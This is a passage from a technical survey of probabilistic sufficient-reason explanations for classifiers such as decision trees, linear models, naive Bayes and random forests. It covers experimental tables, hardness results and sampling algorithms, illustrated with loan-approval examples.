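The solver's results may not be the true minimum, however, because it considered only features on the instance's own path through the tree. Those are the only features that matter for strict reasons, but others can help when the guarantee is below 100%. Suppose the first question has ten equally likely answers. The applicant's answer leads to a question about income, and the other nine lead to a question about savings. Each of these questions has two equally likely answers, one of which means approval, and the applicant has the approving answer to both. Her savings are not on her path, yet naming them alone gives a guarantee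 of 95%. On the path, her first answer alone gives 50% and her income alone gives 55%, so a solver restricted to the path would need both to reach 95%.

### A comparison with Anchors

Izza and colleagues also ran Anchors on the same trees with its usual precision target of 95%. When Anchors used its normal samples, based on the training data, its explanations had average guarantees between 32% and 77%. Those figures are a little unfair to it, since Izza and colleagues computed the guarantees under the uniform distribution. They therefore ran it again with uniform samples:

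| Data set | Anchors: features | Anchors: guarantee | Solver at 95%: features | Solver at 95%: guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kr-vs-kp | 3.6 | 97.3% | 3.9 | 98.1% |
| adult | 10.0 | 93.7% | 6.2 | 98.4% |
| dermatology | 13.1 | 87.2% | 4.1 | 99.7% |
| soybean | 19.2 | 75.0% | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| letter | 13.7 | 66.3% | 8.0 | 99.6% |
| spambase | 28.0 | 65.3% | 3.7 | 96.1% |
| texture | 17.5 | 31.6% | 5.4 | 99.3% |

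The anchors reached 95% on average only on kr-vs-kp. On spambase they were more than seven times as long as the solver's explanations, had a much lower guarantee and took nearly 14 minutes each to compute.

Izza and colleagues also criticize Anchors for naming features that are not on the instance's path. On spambase, these made up 86% of the features in its uniform explanations. The savings example shows that such a feature is not always a mistake. The low guarantees are the more serious problem. The solver does have an advantage in this comparison, because it reads the tree directly, while Anchors can only submit inputs and observe the answers. Anchors can therefore also be used when a classifier's owner keeps the model secret.

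### Naive Bayes classifiers, random forests and neural networks

A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so on a logarithmic scale it adds up the evidence from each feature, much like a linear model. In the example of the radio listener who likes only stations 1 and 5, the listener's opinions of stations 1, 2 and 5 form a strict reason for the prediction "young". Dropping station 2 lowers the guarantee to 7/8, and dropping station 1 instead lowers it to 6/8.

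Izza and colleagues count the completions of such a classifier by rounding the weights and filling in a table of how many combinations reach each total. They then drop features, starting with those that have the smallest effect. The next table shows average sizes from a test in which they tried to shorten every strict reason with more than four features.

| Data set | Certainty | 98% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
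| kr-vs-kp | 12.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| mushroom | 10.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| adult | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| vote | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| xd6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

As in the constructed model, the first step below certainty can shorten the explanation the most. On kr-vs-kp, lowering the probability from 100% to 98% halves the explanation, and lowering it further to 90% removes only about one more feature. On xd6, an artificial data set, the explanation shrinks little at any of these levels.

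The later paper by Izza and colleagues extends the method to random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Exact counting is impractical here, so they estimate each guarantee from random completions. This gives a slightly weaker promise, that the true guarantee is very likely to be no more than a small margin below the threshold. On the single decision trees from the earlier experiments, the estimates led to explanations within about 0.2 features of the solver's average. With a threshold of 95%, seven of their 17 forests gave these results:

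| Data set | Certainty | 95% | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 21.5 | 2.9 | 96% |
| german | 12.3 | 3.2 | 97% |
| soybean | 15.6 | 8.9 | 97% |
| recidivism | 7.9 | 5.8 | 97% |
| tic_tac_toe | 5.0 | 3.3 | 97% |
| lending | 2.2 | 1.7 | 99% |
| parity5+5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 99% |

The german data set contains loan applicants labeled as good or bad credit risks, so it resembles the case of the bank customer. A strict explanation of a decision on this data set has about 12 features, which is a lot to list in a letter, while an explanation with a 95% guarantee has about three.

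Starting the procedure from a larger set usually made little difference. On agaricus, a data set about mushrooms, Izza and colleagues first started from a strict reason with ten features and then from the 20 features that occur in at least one strict reason. The results averaged 3.3 and 3.4 features. On the adult data set, one of the exceptions, the larger starting set led to 5.0 features instead of 3.2.

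They also tested binarized neural networks, whose internal signals take only two values, on images of handwritten digits. Each network distinguished between two digits, and the threshold was 99%. For zeros and eights, the average explanation shrank from 28.8 pixels to 10.1. The smallest reduction was for twos and sixes, from 18.6 pixels to 12.0. Small errors in the estimate matter more at such a high threshold, so Izza and colleagues replaced sampling with an approximate counting program. The program was slow, averaging 28 seconds to almost six minutes per explanation, and 11 of the 100 runs on zeros and eights exceeded the time limit.

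### Longer explanations for higher model confidence

A strict sufficient reason can cover people about whom the classifier is nearly undecided. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) look for explanations that exclude such cases. They use boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small trees into a score. A score of zero is the boundary between the two decisions and corresponds to 50% confidence, and confidence rises with distance from zero.

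For each explanation, Chagas and colleagues compute the classifier's lowest confidence in its decision across all completions. They then run the feature-dropping procedure, changed so that it drops a feature only if this minimum stays above a chosen level. In one case from the adult dataset, the classifier was 98% confident in its prediction for a person. A strict reason with five features also covered someone for whom it was only 51% confident. An explanation with six features, which replaced the person's occupation and age with three other features, raised this minimum to 89%.

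The researchers set the required score at a quarter, half or three quarters of the instance's own score. The table gives the average explanation sizes for positive predictions, with the average lowest confidence in brackets.

| Data set | Strict reason | Quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 13.25 (52%) | 15.15 (71%) | 17.45 (83%) | 19.12 (89%) |
| adult | 4.86 (58%) | 5.06 (71%) | 5.60 (79%) | 6.69 (84%) |
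| MAGIC | 3.52 (59%) | 4.03 (70%) | 4.38 (77%) | 5.29 (81%) |
| mushroom | 3.30 (62%) | 4.65 (91%) | 6.03 (97%) | 8.03 (99%) |

Chagas and colleagues describe the increase in length as modest, noting that the six extra features on spambase are only about 10% of the 57 in the data set. But a reader sees only the explanation, which is 44% longer on spambase and more than twice as long on mushroom. Higher confidence does not always require a longer explanation. Depending on the data set and the prediction, between 1% and 34% of the strict reasons had an alternative of the same size with a higher minimum confidence.

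In this trade-off, the guarantee stays at 100%, and adding features raises the model's confidence in the least certain completion. A δ-sufficient reason goes in the opposite direction, giving up part of the guarantee to be shorter.

Like strict sufficiency, a minimum on the model's confidence is monotone, so a single pass of the dropping procedure always gives a subset-minimal result. A single pass does not always do so when the guarantee is below 100%. For a refused customer, a higher minimum confidence would mean that the bank's model classified everyone the explanation covers with reasonable confidence, but it would not make the explanation easier to read.

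### When the exchange is steep and when it is flat

How much an explanation can shrink depends on the classifier as well as the data. On adult, strict reasons average 6.8 features for both the decision tree and the naive Bayes classifier. At 95%, the average falls to 6.2 for the tree and 3.9 for naive Bayes. For the random forest, it falls from 5.6 to 3.2. The figures are not fully comparable, because the experiments prepared the data and searched for explanations differently, but the gap between the tree and the other two classifiers is large.

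Izza and colleagues also tested decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that separate branches can rejoin. There was a similar contrast on tic-tac-toe, where at 95% the average explanation shrank from 5.0 features to 3.3 for the forest but only from 7.7 to 7.5 for the decision diagram.

Accepting a slightly lower probability tends to shorten an explanation a lot when a classifier adds up many small contributions and the features in the explanation already put the typical completion well on the right side of the threshold. A strict reason must hold even if all the remaining features go against the decision at once. In a random completion, some support the decision and others oppose it, so they largely cancel out. Naive Bayes classifiers work like this, and the votes in a forest may have a similar effect.

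Accepting a lower probability barely shortens an explanation when a single missing feature can overturn the decision in a large share of completions. The extreme case is parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain features is odd or even. If an explanation names all but one of those features, the last one still decides the answer, so the guarantee is exactly 50%, the same as if the explanation named none of them. The parity5+5 data set has five features of this kind and five irrelevant ones, which explains why a 95% threshold did so little to shorten the explanations for its forest.

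Between these extremes, the result can depend on the exact threshold. On corral, a small artificial data set, the explanations for a decision diagram have three features at both 100% and 95%. At 90% they have two, with a guarantee of 93.8%. A lender that offered only 95% explanations would not learn that accepting a guarantee 1.2 percentage points lower removes one of the three features. It is therefore worth computing the size at several thresholds, or fixing the number of features first and reporting the guarantee they give.

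## A linear model, where a tolerance makes short explanations computable

Subercaseaux and colleagues point out that earlier methods for finding probabilistic explanations, including the feature-dropping procedures of Izza and colleagues, give no guarantee about the explanation's length. For linear models, they provide an algorithm that finds a shortest explanation for a probability guarantee close to the one requested, in time that grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Finding a shortest explanation for the exact guarantee requested is as hard as counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

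### Why an exact target is hard

The hardness comes from the knapsack counting problem, which is to count how many selections from a set of items fit into a knapsack of limited capacity. If the items weigh 3, 5, 6 and 7 and the knapsack holds at most 8, six of the 16 possible selections fit: the empty one, each item alone, and the 3 together with the 5. Counting the selections that fit is #P-hard in general, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P.

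This becomes a question about explanations in a linear model that has four features, with weights 3, 5, 6 and 7, and a threshold of 13. The instance has the value 1 for every feature, so its total is 21, which is 8 above the threshold. The empty explanation leaves all four features open. A completion that sets some of them to 0 lowers the total by their weights, so the answer stays yes exactly when those weights add up to at most 8. The features set to 0 correspond to the items in the knapsack. Six of the 16 completions keep the answer, so the guarantee of the empty explanation is 6/16.

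Suppose someone had a fast algorithm for the exact size of the minimum δ-sufficient reason. Running it with δ = 8/16 gives a size above zero, so fewer than eight selections fit. With δ = 4/16 and then δ = 6/16, the size is zero, so at least six fit. With δ = 7/16 it is above zero, so exactly six fit. Each run halves the range of possible counts, so n items need at most n + 1 runs, even though there are 2^n selections. A fast algorithm for explanation size would therefore also count knapsack selections quickly.

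The printed proof mistakenly sets the threshold at one more than the capacity, which would be 9 here, so ten completions get a yes instead of six. The conclusion still holds, because ten is the number of selections that do not fit, and subtracting it from 16 gives the right count. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this subtraction in an earlier proof that computing a guarantee exactly is #P-hard for linear models.

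This argument depends on whether a probability reaches m/2^n or falls short by a single completion. With 60 features, one completion is less than a quintillionth of the total. An algorithm for the exact problem has to detect that difference, even though no bank customer would care about it.

For a linear model, a shortest explanation with a 100% guarantee is easy to find, but one with a guarantee of exactly 95% can be very hard to find. To check a strict sufficient reason, it is enough to give every open feature its least favorable value and see whether the decision stays the same, without counting completions. In the four-feature model, the features with weights 7 and 6 reach the threshold of 13 by themselves, so naming those two is enough. Barceló and colleagues prove that a simple greedy method always finds a minimum strict reason for a linear model in time proportional to the model's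 size.

### Allowing the target to move

Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the hard cases by letting the target level δ vary slightly. An explanation is a **(δ, ε)-minimum sufficient reason** if it is a minimum δ*-sufficient reason for some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. This means its guarantee is at least δ*, and no explanation with fewer features has a guarantee that high.

In the four-feature model with a target of 7/16 and a tolerance of 1/16, the empty explanation qualifies because it is the shortest that reaches the level 6/16. The explanation that names only the feature with weight 7 also qualifies, because its guarantee is 5/8 and no shorter explanation reaches the level 8/16. An algorithm can return either one, so it no longer has to determine whether six or seven selections fit.

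The tolerance applies to the level, not to the explanation's actual guarantee, which is always at least δ − ε but can be well above δ + ε if the last feature added raises it a lot. The explanation is no shorter than the minimum for δ − ε and no longer than the minimum for δ + ε. Those two lengths can be far apart, as in the model with one heavy feature and many light ones, so a small tolerance does not ensure a small difference in length. A customer who wants the list to be no longer than the minimum for δ can shift the interval down, and a lender who never wants the guarantee to fall below δ can shift it up.

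### Scoring the features

The algorithm begins by giving each feature a score. Write w for the weights, x for the instance and L(x) for the model's decision, which is 1 or 0. The score of feature i is

s_i = w_i · (2x_i − 1) · (2L(x) − 1).

Each bracket is 1 or −1, so the score is the feature's weight or its negative. The score is positive if the feature's current value supports the decision and negative if it counts against it.

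Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with five features, weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and a threshold of 5. The instance is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). They attach no meaning to the features, but one can read them as a small credit score:

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owns a home | 5 | yes | 5 |
| 2. Has a savings account | 1 | no | −1 |
| 3. Has missed a payment | −3 | no | 3 |
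| 4. Has a permanent job | 2 | yes | 2 |
| 5. Moved recently | −1 | yes | −1 |

The applicant's total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the model approves her. Her clean payment record has a positive score because a missed payment would lower her total by three points. Her lack of a savings account has a negative score because having one would raise her total by one point.

If an explanation adds the features in order of score, its guarantee develops as follows:

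| Features named | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| home | 1/2 |
| home, payment record | 7/8 |
| home, payment record, job | 1 |
| all but the recent move | 1 |
| all five | 1 |

Of the ten explanations of size two, the best uses the first two features. The next best uses the home and the job and has a guarantee of only 5/8. The worst uses the savings account and the recent move and has a guarantee of 1/8.

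### Why the highest scores come first

To see why this order always works, we can start from the applicant and change some of the features that the explanation leaves open. Each changed feature lowers her total by its score, or raises it if the score is negative. Her total is one point above the threshold, so she stays approved exactly when the scores of the changed features add up to at most 1. The guarantee is the probability of this under the uniform distribution, where each open feature changes independently with probability 1/2. The same reasoning applies to a refused applicant, except that the sum must be strictly less than the number of points she is missing.

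Suppose an explanation names one feature, such as the applicant's job, with a score of 2, and leaves open another with a higher score, such as her payment record, with a score of 3. If the two are swapped, the coin that determined whether she lost three points now determines whether she loses two, and all the other coins work as before. However the coins fall, she loses no more points than before, so the guarantee cannot go down. Repeating such swaps turns any explanation with k features into the one that names the k highest scores, so that explanation has the highest guarantee of its size. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove the same fact by checking four cases, one for each combination of values of the two features.

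The guarantee also never falls as features are added to the explanation in the order of the sorted list. Adding a feature with a positive score removes one way to lose points, so it cannot lower the guarantee. Once the explanation includes every feature with a positive score, changing the others cannot hurt the applicant, so the guarantee is 100% from that point on. The minimum size for a level δ* is therefore the first position on the list where the guarantee reaches δ*.

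Guarantees are still not monotone in general, so adding a feature can lower them. If the explanation names the home and then the savings account, out of sorted order, the guarantee falls from 1/2 to 3/8. But the algorithm never needs to consider such sets. With 500 features, there are about 2.5 × 10^20 explanations of size ten, and because the list is sorted, the algorithm has to check only one of them.

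### Drawing a level and searching for the size

What remains is to find the right position on the list without computing any guarantee exactly. With d features in total, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the feature scores and sort the features from highest to lowest.
2. Draw a level δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, with all values equally likely.
3. Take the middle one, k, of the sizes that are still possible (at the start, 0 to d). Generate many random completions of the explanation that names the top k features, and record the share that get the same decision as the instance.
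4. If this share is at least δ*, rule out all sizes above k. Otherwise rule out k and everything below it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one size is left, then return that many top features together with δ*.

Suppose the approved applicant asks for a guarantee of 90% with a tolerance of five percentage points, so the level lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The search starts with two features, whose guarantee is 0.875. If the level is below that, the search checks one feature, whose guarantee of 1/2 is too low, and returns two. If the level is above 0.875, it checks four features, then three, and returns three. The range from 0.85 to 0.875 is a quarter of the interval, so if the estimates are accurate enough, a quarter of the draws give the applicant two features and the rest give her three.

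Both answers satisfy the definition, but two identical applicants could receive different lists. A lender could avoid this by drawing the level once and using it for everyone. It should also not present the level as the guarantee. The three-feature list has a guarantee of 100% even when an applicant receives it with a level of 0.91, so an estimate of the guarantee would be more informative.

### Why the level is random

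A sampled estimate can land on the wrong side of the level if the true guarantee is very close to it. Suppose the level were fixed at 7/8, which is the true guarantee for the home and the payment record. Their estimate would fall below 7/8 about half the time, however many completions the algorithm sampled, and the algorithm would then return three features although two are enough. A random level is unlikely to be that close to the true guarantee.

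The interval has length 2ε. The levels within a distance t of a particular guarantee take up a length of at most 2t, so the chance of drawing one of them is at most t/ε. The binary search checks about log d sizes, where the logarithm has base 2. Subercaseaux and colleagues set

t = εγ / log d,

where γ is the failure probability. The chance that the level falls within t of any one guarantee is then at most γ / log d, and adding this up over log d guarantees gives γ.

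The sampling must then be accurate to within t. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate from M completions is off by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2t²M). Setting this equal to γ / log d and solving for M gives

M = (log² d) / (2ε²γ²) · ln(2 log d / γ).

Each completion takes about d steps to generate and classify, and the search needs M completions for each of about log d sizes. The total is about d/(ε²γ²) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving either the tolerance ε or the failure probability γ quadruples the running time. The strong dependence on γ is unusual, because sampling methods normally need only a few more samples to make failure much less likely. It arises here because a smaller γ requires the algorithm to distinguish levels and guarantees that are closer together.

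This argument has a gap, because the sizes that the search checks are not fixed before the level is drawn. For the approved applicant, the search checks either 2 then 1, or 2, 4 and then 3, depending on the level. According to the printed proof, only one sequence is possible once the level is far enough from the guarantees in that sequence. In a model with very many features, hundreds of guarantees can lie inside the interval. The level is then much more likely than calculated to be close to one of them, and the search may return one feature too many or too few for the level it drew. This usually does no harm, because the explanation is still minimum for a nearby level, which is enough to meet the definition.

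### The cost, and a cheaper method

With 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a case that Subercaseaux and colleagues say takes a lot of computation, the formula gives about 300 million completions for each size checked. The search checks up to nine sizes, for a total of up to 2.7 billion completions with 500 feature values each. The proof also allows three separate chances of failure, so the algorithm has to run with γ/3 instead of γ to be 99% sure of success. This raises the count to 3.1 billion completions per size and 28 billion in total. A computer that processes a billion feature values per second would need nearly four hours to explain one decision.

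Another method satisfies the same definition with much less computation and also closes the gap in the proof. It uses the same sorted list but needs only one batch of samples for all explanation sizes. Each sample is a random completion of the empty explanation. If a sample's decision differs from the applicant's, the method restores her values one at a time, starting with the highest score, until the decisions match. It records how many features this took, or zero if the decisions matched from the start. Once they match, restoring further features in this order cannot undo the match, for the same reason that the guarantee never falls along the list.

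In one completion, the approved applicant has no home but has a savings account and has not moved recently. Losing the home takes away five points and the other changes add two, so her total is 3 and the model refuses her. Restoring the home brings her total to 8, so this sample needs one feature. In another completion, the only changes are that she has missed a payment and has no permanent job. Her total is 1, and the model approves her only after the procedure has restored her home ownership (which had not changed), her payment record and her job, so this sample needs three features.

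The guarantee of the top k features is the probability that a sample needs at most k. One batch therefore estimates all the guarantees together. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about estimating a whole distribution from samples, puts the chance that any of these estimates is off by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2ε²M). To keep this below γ, it is enough to take

M = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

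samples and choose the smallest k for which at least a share δ of the samples need k features or fewer.

This k satisfies the definition whenever all the estimates are within ε. The true guarantee of the top k features is then at least δ − ε, and that of the top k − 1 is below δ + ε. The two guarantees differ because at least one sample needed exactly k features. The top k features therefore reach some level within the tolerance that the top k − 1 do not, so they are a minimum explanation for that level. (If k is zero, no shorter explanation exists and the lower bound of δ − ε is enough.) The method therefore does not need a random level.

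The next table compares the two methods for 500 features and a failure probability of 1%.

| Tolerance | Completions, published algorithm | Completions, one shared batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 billion | 265 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 trillion | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 280 trillion | 2.6 million |

A lender using a linear model therefore doesn't need a tolerance as large as ten percentage points. With a shared batch, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points takes one to two seconds at the same computing speed. Serving the customer who is offered 94.9997% instead of 95% would still take almost 300 billion samples, because it requires a tolerance of 0.0003 percentage points.

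### When no tolerance is needed

Knapsack counting is hard only when the weights are large numbers. If they are small whole numbers, a program can go through the features one at a time and keep a table of how many combinations reach each possible total. Barceló and colleagues prove that this makes exact guarantees practical to compute for linear models with these weights.

Many credit scorecards award whole-number points. The 1,000-feature score with one heavy feature has totals between 0 and 1,999, so computing its table takes about two million additions. If the features are sorted by score, a binary search can find the exact minimum explanation for any guarantee using at most ten such tables. Under the uniform distribution, the tolerance is unnecessary for scores like this.

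The table becomes too large when the weights have many digits, as they usually do when a learning algorithm sets them. If 500 weights between 0 and 1 have six decimal places, the total can take up to 500 million values, and a single table may need 250 billion additions. Rounding the weights to three decimal places makes the table a thousand times smaller, but the explanation is then for a slightly different model.

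For very small tolerances, better approximate counting may help. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that estimates the number of selections that fit, to within a relative error η, in time close to n + 1/η for n items. The randomized method it improves on takes time that grows with 1/η², as plain sampling does. For a tolerance of 0.000003, 1/η is about 330,000 and 1/η² is about 110 billion. The bound leaves out constant factors that could be large, so the new method may not be faster in practice.

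### Dropping features from a linear model

Linear models also avoid one problem with dropping features one at a time. For other classifiers, a locally minimal explanation can contain a smaller valid one. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for a linear model with binary features, so every locally minimal explanation is also subset-minimal. Their proof holds whenever the open features are sampled independently, even with different probabilities.

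To see why, suppose that a locally minimal explanation contains a smaller valid one. If any feature found only in the larger explanation had a negative score, removing it would not lower that explanation's guarantee, which contradicts local minimality. So none of these features has a negative score, and adding them to the smaller explanation never lowers its guarantee. Adding all but one of them therefore gives a valid explanation one feature shorter than the larger one, which again contradicts local minimality.

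A subset-minimal explanation can still be longer than necessary. For the approved applicant and δ = 1/2, home ownership alone is enough. But if the procedure tries to drop home ownership first, it succeeds, because the other four features together still have a guarantee of exactly 1/2. It can then drop the savings account and the recent move, which leaves the payment record and the job. Neither of these can be dropped, so the procedure returns two features instead of one. The procedure avoids this if it tries to drop the lowest-scoring features first, because it then follows the sorted list from the bottom up.

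### Binary features and equal chances of change

The result covers only features with two values, and Subercaseaux and colleagues leave categorical and real-valued features to future work. A lender could split age into bands and treat each band as a yes-or-no feature, but the uniform distribution would then include applicants who are in two age bands at once, or in none, so the guarantee would be based partly on people who cannot exist.

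The greedy choice also requires every open feature to be equally likely to change, as it is under the uniform distribution. Subercaseaux and colleagues remark that the same argument works whenever all features have the same probability of being 1. The argument does work if the instance's values are all 1 or all 0, but it can fail if they are mixed.

Take a model with weights (2, −3), a threshold of 2 and the instance (1, 0), and let each feature be 1 with probability 0.1. The model's output is yes. The scores, which measure how much the total would fall if each feature changed, are 2 and 3, so the rule chooses the second feature. With only that feature fixed, the total reaches the threshold only when the first feature is 1, so the explanation has a guarantee of 10%. Fixing the first feature instead gives 90%, the probability that the second feature is 0. The rule chooses the worse explanation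 because its scores don't account for how likely each feature is to change.

The swapping argument fails in the same way when features have different probabilities, as they do among real applicants. Subercaseaux and colleagues expect this case to need new techniques.

Later work does not seem to have provided them. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) still calls the result for linear models the main positive result to date on finding small probabilistic explanations. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) does allow features with several values and unequal probabilities, as long as the features are independent. But its method looks for one set of features that predicts a classifier's decisions well on average over all inputs. A regulator could use such a set to see which features a lender's model mostly relies on, but the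 set could have a low guarantee for a particular refused applicant.

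## Decision trees, where a tolerance does not make the problem easy

People often call decision trees interpretable because anyone can follow the questions from the top of the tree to a decision. The guarantee of a given explanation is also easy to compute for a tree, but choosing which features to name is hard. For linear models, sorting the features by score determines which ones to name, and only the exact count is hard. A tolerance around the target probability makes counting easier, so it helps with linear models but does little for trees.

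### Easy to count, hard to choose

*Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization* (Bounia and Koriche, 2023) gives a small decision tree with three yes-or-no features. The paper's features are abstract, so this example uses loan features instead. The tree first checks whether the application is joint. It approves a sole applicant unless she has enclosed a partner's payslip, which would contradict the rest of her form. It refuses a joint application without the partner's payslip, and approves one with the payslip only if there is a deposit. Suppose the tree approves an applicant whose joint application includes the payslip and a deposit.

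A program computes a guarantee by adding up the chances of reaching each approving leaf, where a leaf is the decision at the end of a path. The chance is 0 if the path contradicts a named feature. Otherwise, it is (1/2)^k, where k is the number of open features on the path. If the explanation names only the deposit, the two approving leaves have a chance of 1/4 each, so the guarantee is 1/2. Bounia and Koriche show that the work grows at most in proportion to the number of named features times the size of the tree.

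| Features named | Completions refused | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 3/8 |
| joint | 3 of 4 | 1/4 |
| payslip | 3 of 4 | 1/4 |
| deposit | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| joint, payslip | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| joint, deposit | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| payslip, deposit | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 of 1 | 1 |

For δ = 1/2, the deposit alone is enough. But if the feature-dropping procedure tries to drop the deposit first, it succeeds and is left with the other two features. It then cannot drop either of them, because each alone gives a guarantee of only 1/4. The result is locally minimal, and even subset-minimal, but twice as long as necessary.

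Choosing the features for a strict reason is a covering problem. The explanation must block every refusing leaf by naming at least one feature on which the applicant differs from the path to that leaf. In this tree, she differs from each of the three refusing paths in exactly one feature, a different one each time, so the strict reason must name all three features. In a larger tree, one feature can block many leaves, and the groups of leaves that different features block can overlap, which makes it hard to find the smallest set of features that blocks every refusing leaf.

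### Exact reasons and general classifiers

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree's decision has a strict reason with at most k features is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. The same question is easy for linear models. For neural networks with several layers, it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class most researchers believe to be harder than NP, because checking even one proposed reason requires ruling out every bad completion. For a tree, that check only requires looking at each leaf.

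A fast algorithm can still find a strict reason for a tree that is fairly close in size to the smallest one. It repeatedly adds the feature that blocks the most refusing leaves not yet blocked. A standard result on covering problems guarantees that this uses at most 1 + ln L times as many features as necessary, where L is the number of refusing leaves. For 500 refusing leaves this bound is about 7, but the actual factor is often much smaller. *Using Submodular Optimization to Approximate Minimum-Size Abductive Path Explanations for Tree-Based Models* (Bounia, 2025) applies a related kind of optimization to strict reasons drawn from the applicant's own path.

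The earliest hardness results for probabilistic explanations are about Boolean circuits, which can represent any classifier with binary features. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. An algorithm for such a problem has to find a good set and, for each candidate, answer a counting question, such as whether the classifier outputs yes for more than half of the completions. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) gives the range of thresholds for the completeness result as 1/2 ≤ δ < 1.

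Wäldchen and colleagues also consider a version with a gap, in which an algorithm doesn't have to decide cases where the guarantee is close to the threshold. Random sampling can then replace exact counting, but the search remains just as hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any constant above 0. Listing all d features is already within a factor of d, so the best possible bound is hardly better than that.

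Kozachinskiy (2023) sketches the idea behind this proof in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*. The proof starts from SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. It replaces each variable with a group of, say, 20 features and treats the variable as true only if all 20 are 1. An explanation that names the whole group makes the variable true, while one that leaves the group open makes it false in all but about one in a million completions. Choosing which groups to name is therefore the same as choosing values for the variables, even if the guarantee allows a small error.

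*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the hardness result for approximation factors close to d to neural networks with continuous inputs, the kind in common use. It also covers explanations that fill in the open features with one fixed set of values, such as a black background for an image. Checking such an explanation involves only one completion and no counting, but finding the smallest one is still NP-complete and just as hard to approximate.

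### Trees below certainty

The circuit results left open whether the problem was easier for trees. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem for trees is in NP, because a computer can check in polynomial time whether a proposed set meets the guarantee. The paper also conjectures that the problem is NP-hard. Arenas and colleagues proved the conjecture a year later, showing that for every fixed δ above 0 and up to 1, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum δ-sufficient reason for trees unless P = NP.

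Arenas and colleagues also prove that finding a subset-minimal explanation is hard, which is more surprising because dropping features one at a time solves that problem easily when δ = 1. When δ < 1, that procedure can miss a smaller valid explanation, and they show that it is NP-hard to tell whether some part of an explanation has a guarantee at least as high as the whole. Their proof is a reduction from the clique problem, which involves finding a large group of mutual friends. It applies to algorithms that must work for any δ the user enters, and does not settle whether the problem is also hard for a single fixed value such as 0.95.

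Explanations are easier to compute for two kinds of tree. The first is a tree in which each branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. An algorithm can work upwards from the leaves, storing the best guarantee for every explanation size and every choice of the shared features, and find even the minimum explanation in polynomial time. The second is a monotone tree, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. Dropping features one at a time then gives a subset-minimal explanation, although finding a minimum one remains hard at δ = 1. A lender could require its tree to be monotone, for example by ensuring that a deposit or a longer employment record never turns an approval into a rejection. The small loan tree is not monotone, because a partner's payslip helps joint applicants but hurts sole applicants.

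For other trees, Arenas and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. For strict reasons, the formula has one variable for each feature, showing whether the explanation names it, and one for each point in the tree, showing whether any completion can reach it. The formula requires that no completion reaches a leaf with the wrong decision and that the explanation names at most k features. They run the solver with different values of k to find the smallest that works.

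When δ is below 1, the formula must also add up the completions that reach each leaf with the right decision and compare the total with the threshold. This takes binary arithmetic written out in logic, which makes the formula much larger. (The printed outline miscounts these completions. It raises 2 to the number of open features on the path to the leaf, when it should be the number off the path.)

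Using a laptop, the researchers tested the method on five-by-five-pixel pictures, each showing a tall or a wide rectangle. Every entry in the table is an average over three tall rectangles.

| Required guarantee | Features, 30 leaves | Features, 40 leaves | Features, 50 leaves | Seconds, 50 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
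| 90% | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 26.6 |
| 95% | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 33.1 |
| 100% | 6.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 0.04 |

Accepting 95% instead of requiring certainty removes three of the ten features for the tree with 40 leaves, but less than one on average for the tree with 50. Finding a reason for the larger tree also takes about 750 times as long at 95%, because the simpler formula works only for certainty. With that formula, the solver could handle 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits and trees with up to 500 leaves, taking at most 2.6 seconds on average to find strict reasons. These reasons had 17 to 44 pixels for pictures of the digit 1 and three to seven for other digits.

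### Why a tolerance does not help

Arenas and colleagues left open how well a fast algorithm could approximate the smallest explanation for a tree. Kozachinskiy's answer is that below certainty it can do almost no better than for circuits. Take any small positive number β and trees with n features. The theorem is that no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell these two situations apart:

- Some explanation with at most n^β features has a guarantee of at least 1 − β.
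- Every explanation with a guarantee of at least β has at least n − n^β features.

With β = 1/4 and 10,000 features, the choice is between a case where ten features give 75% and one where even 25% takes 9,990. (The theorem concerns how the work grows with n, so these numbers only show the size of the gap.)

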